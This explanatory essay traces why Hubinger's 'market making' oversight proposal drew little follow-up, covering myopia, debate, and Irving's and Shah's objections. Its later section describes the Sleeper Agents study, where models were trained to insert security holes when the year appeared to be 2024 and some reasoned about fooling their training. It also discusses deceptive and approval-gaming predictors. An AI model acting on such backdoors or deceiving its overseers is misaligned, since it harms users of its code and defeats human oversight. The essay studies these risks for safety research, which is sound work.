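| 2024 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3 |
| 2026 (to August) | 2 |

Half of the links date from 2020 and 2021, and at least four of those come from Hubinger's own posts. A link is also weak evidence of interest, since the 2022 count includes a job advertisement.

Obscurity doesn't explain much of the lack of follow-up work, because researchers had plenty of chances to hear about the idea. The post drew 40 comments. Shah drafted a summary of it for the *Alignment Newsletter*, and two issues linked to it in July 2020. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* described the procedure in 2023, and Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery listed it among oversight methods in 2025 without testing it.

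### Market making and learning the prior

The fullest later discussion is in Irving's *Learning the smooth prior*, published in April 2022. It combines notes he wrote in January 2021, as a safety researcher at DeepMind, with comments by Shah and Hubinger.

Its main subject is another of Christiano's schemes, called learning the prior or imitative generalisation. Suppose developers have labelled photographs of dogs and want a model to label photographs of a very different kind. If the huskies in the first set all stood in snow, a network might learn that white pixels mean "husky". Christiano's scheme instead searches for a body of background statements, z, that people find plausible and that accounts for the existing labels. People then use z to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them. The best z is the one with the highest score:

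score of z = ln p(z) + ln p(labels | z)

Here p(z) is the probability people would give to the whole of z before seeing any labels, and Irving doubted that they could estimate it. For example, four wordings of the claim that huskies look like wolves might each have a 90% chance of being true. They are true or false together, so the chance that all four are true is still about 90%. Adding an unrelated but equally likely claim, that tomatoes are usually red, lowers it to about 81%. Someone who treated all five as independent would get 59%. A large z would contain too many such connections for anyone to trace, and a dishonest system could choose statements that hide them.

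Hubinger suggested that market making already contains something like z, because the predictor's forecasts on all possible questions form a body of beliefs. The adversary helps keep these beliefs consistent by quoting the predictor's answers to other questions. Irving's notes include the economist Tyler Cowen's example that a stimulus programme makes sense only if supply is elastic (responds strongly to prices), while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. If the predictor's answers favoured both policies in separate runs, an adversary could quote one answer while arguing about the other.

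This works only when the contradiction is short enough to show the judge. Hubinger acknowledged that if an inconsistency spans too many forecasts for anyone to summarise, market making has no mechanism to correct it.

He also proposed letting debaters quote in the same way. A debater could point out what the opposing model would have answered if asked a different question before it had seen the current one. Debate could then include this feature of market making, which removed one reason to work on market making separately.

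Irving included market making in a 2022 list of theory questions for mathematicians. He found the scheme interesting but doubted that R was the right complexity class for it. One of his concerns was that some theorems about persuading a judge fail when the parties can consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing how. A single speaker can normally convince a polynomial-time judge of any correct answer in PSPACE, for example, but not when a typical black box is involved. Human judgment is closer to such a box than to a program whose code everyone can read. Irving suggested looking for a smaller class that allowed for the limited supply of human data, and nobody appears to have published one. A trainee mentored by Hubinger did follow up *Learning the smooth prior*, but the resulting *Notes on Learning the Prior* set out to explain the issues Irving had raised about Christiano's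 scheme, not market making.

The proposal came up again in October 2024, in the comments on a post about joint scoring rules. A commenter worried that a forecaster might bribe a candidate to drop out of an election and then bet on the rival. Hudson recommended Hubinger's post for its discussion of agents that both predict and influence an outcome, and mentioned that "Evan" had already linked to it. The exchange appears in *All of harsimony's Comments + Replies*.

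Gho and colleagues tested a version in 2025, but they used "myopic" differently from Hubinger. They describe myopic agents as blind to past information, whereas Hubinger's adversary reads the whole transcript and is myopic because it ignores future rewards. Their experiments trained no models, so they could not test myopia in Hubinger's sense, the property that had most attracted him to the scheme.

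### Hubinger's second thoughts

The closest thing to a stated reason is in Hubinger's November 2021 post, *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. He argued that myopic agents could do the powerful things people want from advanced AI without ever having a reason to deceive anyone. He thought imitating HCH was probably safe but not capable enough. In the comments, he offered market making as an example of a stronger objective, but added that it was "a very tricky one" and perhaps not the best example.

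Hubinger suspected that a myopic predictor or adversary would exploit flaws in human approval in unsafe ways rather than deceive people. Researchers call such exploitation Goodharting, after the rule that a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it. He considered it less bad than deception and possibly solvable, but "still a pretty serious problem", and suggested imitative generalisation as a better example.

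He was choosing an example for an argument, so his remark is weaker evidence than a decision to drop a project would be. But it fits his other work that year, when he and Christiano were trying to get models to answer honestly instead of predicting what people would say. Market making trains a model to make that prediction. However, a debate judge can also reward a persuasive falsehood, and that did not stop research on debate.

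### An advantage nobody could check

Hubinger told a commenter in 2020 that, for him, the main point of market making was to get a result similar to debate's through a mechanism more compatible with myopia. Researchers therefore had little reason to switch from debate unless they cared about myopia, and they had no reliable way to check whether a model was myopic.

*Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, presents certain myopic agents as a possible way to build safe AI. Its standard example is an agent that imitates a person and ignores later rewards, so it never imitates badly now to make its later task easier.

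The comments on Hubinger's 2021 post also show little agreement that such agents could be useful. One commenter argued that if a system's plans reliably bring about chosen effects far in the future, something in the system must have reasoned about those effects, and that this reasoning is dangerous by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about alignment, endorsed the argument. Hubinger granted that a competitive myopic agent would have to understand long-term planning fully. He claimed only that it would have no reason to deceive, and he thought the hardest part was training such an agent.

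One approach he recommended in the thread seems a poor fit for market making. It relies on LCDT, a decision theory in which an agent acts as though its choices cannot influence other agents. This suits a model that imitates somebody, but an adversary earns its reward by influencing the predictor. If it treated the predictor as an agent, it would act as though arguing could not increase its reward.

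The lack of a test for myopia could explain why little work followed, since the problem existed from the beginning. But it is a stronger reason not to rely on a market-making system than not to experiment with one, because developers can reward each argument separately without knowing what the model is planning. Debate attracted experiments even though it needs per-episode myopia, which Hubinger considered harder to verify.

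### Was it too difficult to try?

Cost could explain why nobody ran a large market-making experiment, but a small one would have been cheap. Training two models on human judgments would have been expensive in 2020, but debate has similar costs. In both schemes, a judge reads a transcript and gives one verdict. A market-making run arguably gets more training from that verdict, because it is the target for every forecast in the run. Debate researchers have also used weaker models in place of human judges, which would work for market making too.

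Shah suggested simulating his coin example, but neither he nor anyone else appears to have published such a simulation. His doubts about convergence may have discouraged others. He raised them soon after the post appeared, and Hubinger's replies did not settle them. But nobody has given these doubts as a reason for not pursuing the idea, and an objection that is easy to test could just as well have attracted work.

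The complexity results probably did less to discourage follow-up work. Market making had a theoretical advantage over amplification for less than a week in July 2020, until Hubinger published a proof that amplification reached the same complexity class. That may have made market making less exciting to theorists, but Irving still thought it worth their attention two years later.

### Where the researchers went

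During his years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, Hubinger produced ideas much faster than one person could develop them. Market making takes up half a line in his CV from those years, as one of "two new alternative AI safety via debate proposals". The same list includes his comparison of 11 alignment proposals, his two posts on complexity and eight other posts on subjects from inner alignment to how similar advanced AI systems would be to one another.

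He later moved to the AI company Anthropic, where he leads a team that stress-tests the company's safety methods. In episode 39 of AXRP, he explained that discussion of dangerous AI behaviour had long been theoretical because AI systems weren't capable of it. Once they were, researchers could deliberately build a model with a dangerous trait and study it, as biologists study a disease in mice. He calls these models "model organisms".

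For the paper *Sleeper Agents*, he and his colleagues trained models to write safe code when the year appeared to be 2023 and code with security holes when it appeared to be 2024. Standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023, often failed to remove this behaviour from the largest models. Some models had learned to reason explicitly about how to fool their training, which made the behaviour harder to remove from large models and easier to remove from small ones.

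Hubinger had wanted to use myopia to prevent this kind of failure. His new work tested whether developers could remove the behaviour once a model had it. This change of subject came too late to explain the first few years of neglect, but it helps explain why he didn't test market making himself once language models could play the roles.

Debate had several researchers from the start. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it together at OpenAI, where Barnes also worked on it. In May 2022, DeepMind was advertising jobs on a team called Scalable Alignment, and the advertisement links to Hubinger's market-making post. The experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues followed in 2024, and prover-estimator debate in 2025. Someone new to the field who chose debate could join colleagues and build on earlier results, but anyone who chose market making would have had to start almost from nothing.

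A shortage of people fits the dates better than the other explanations, but this is an inference, and even short-staffed teams choose what to work on. Irving and Shah both knew the proposal well and had technical reservations. Shah thought it was less competitive than debate almost as soon as he had read it, and Irving doubted the strongest theorem in its favour.
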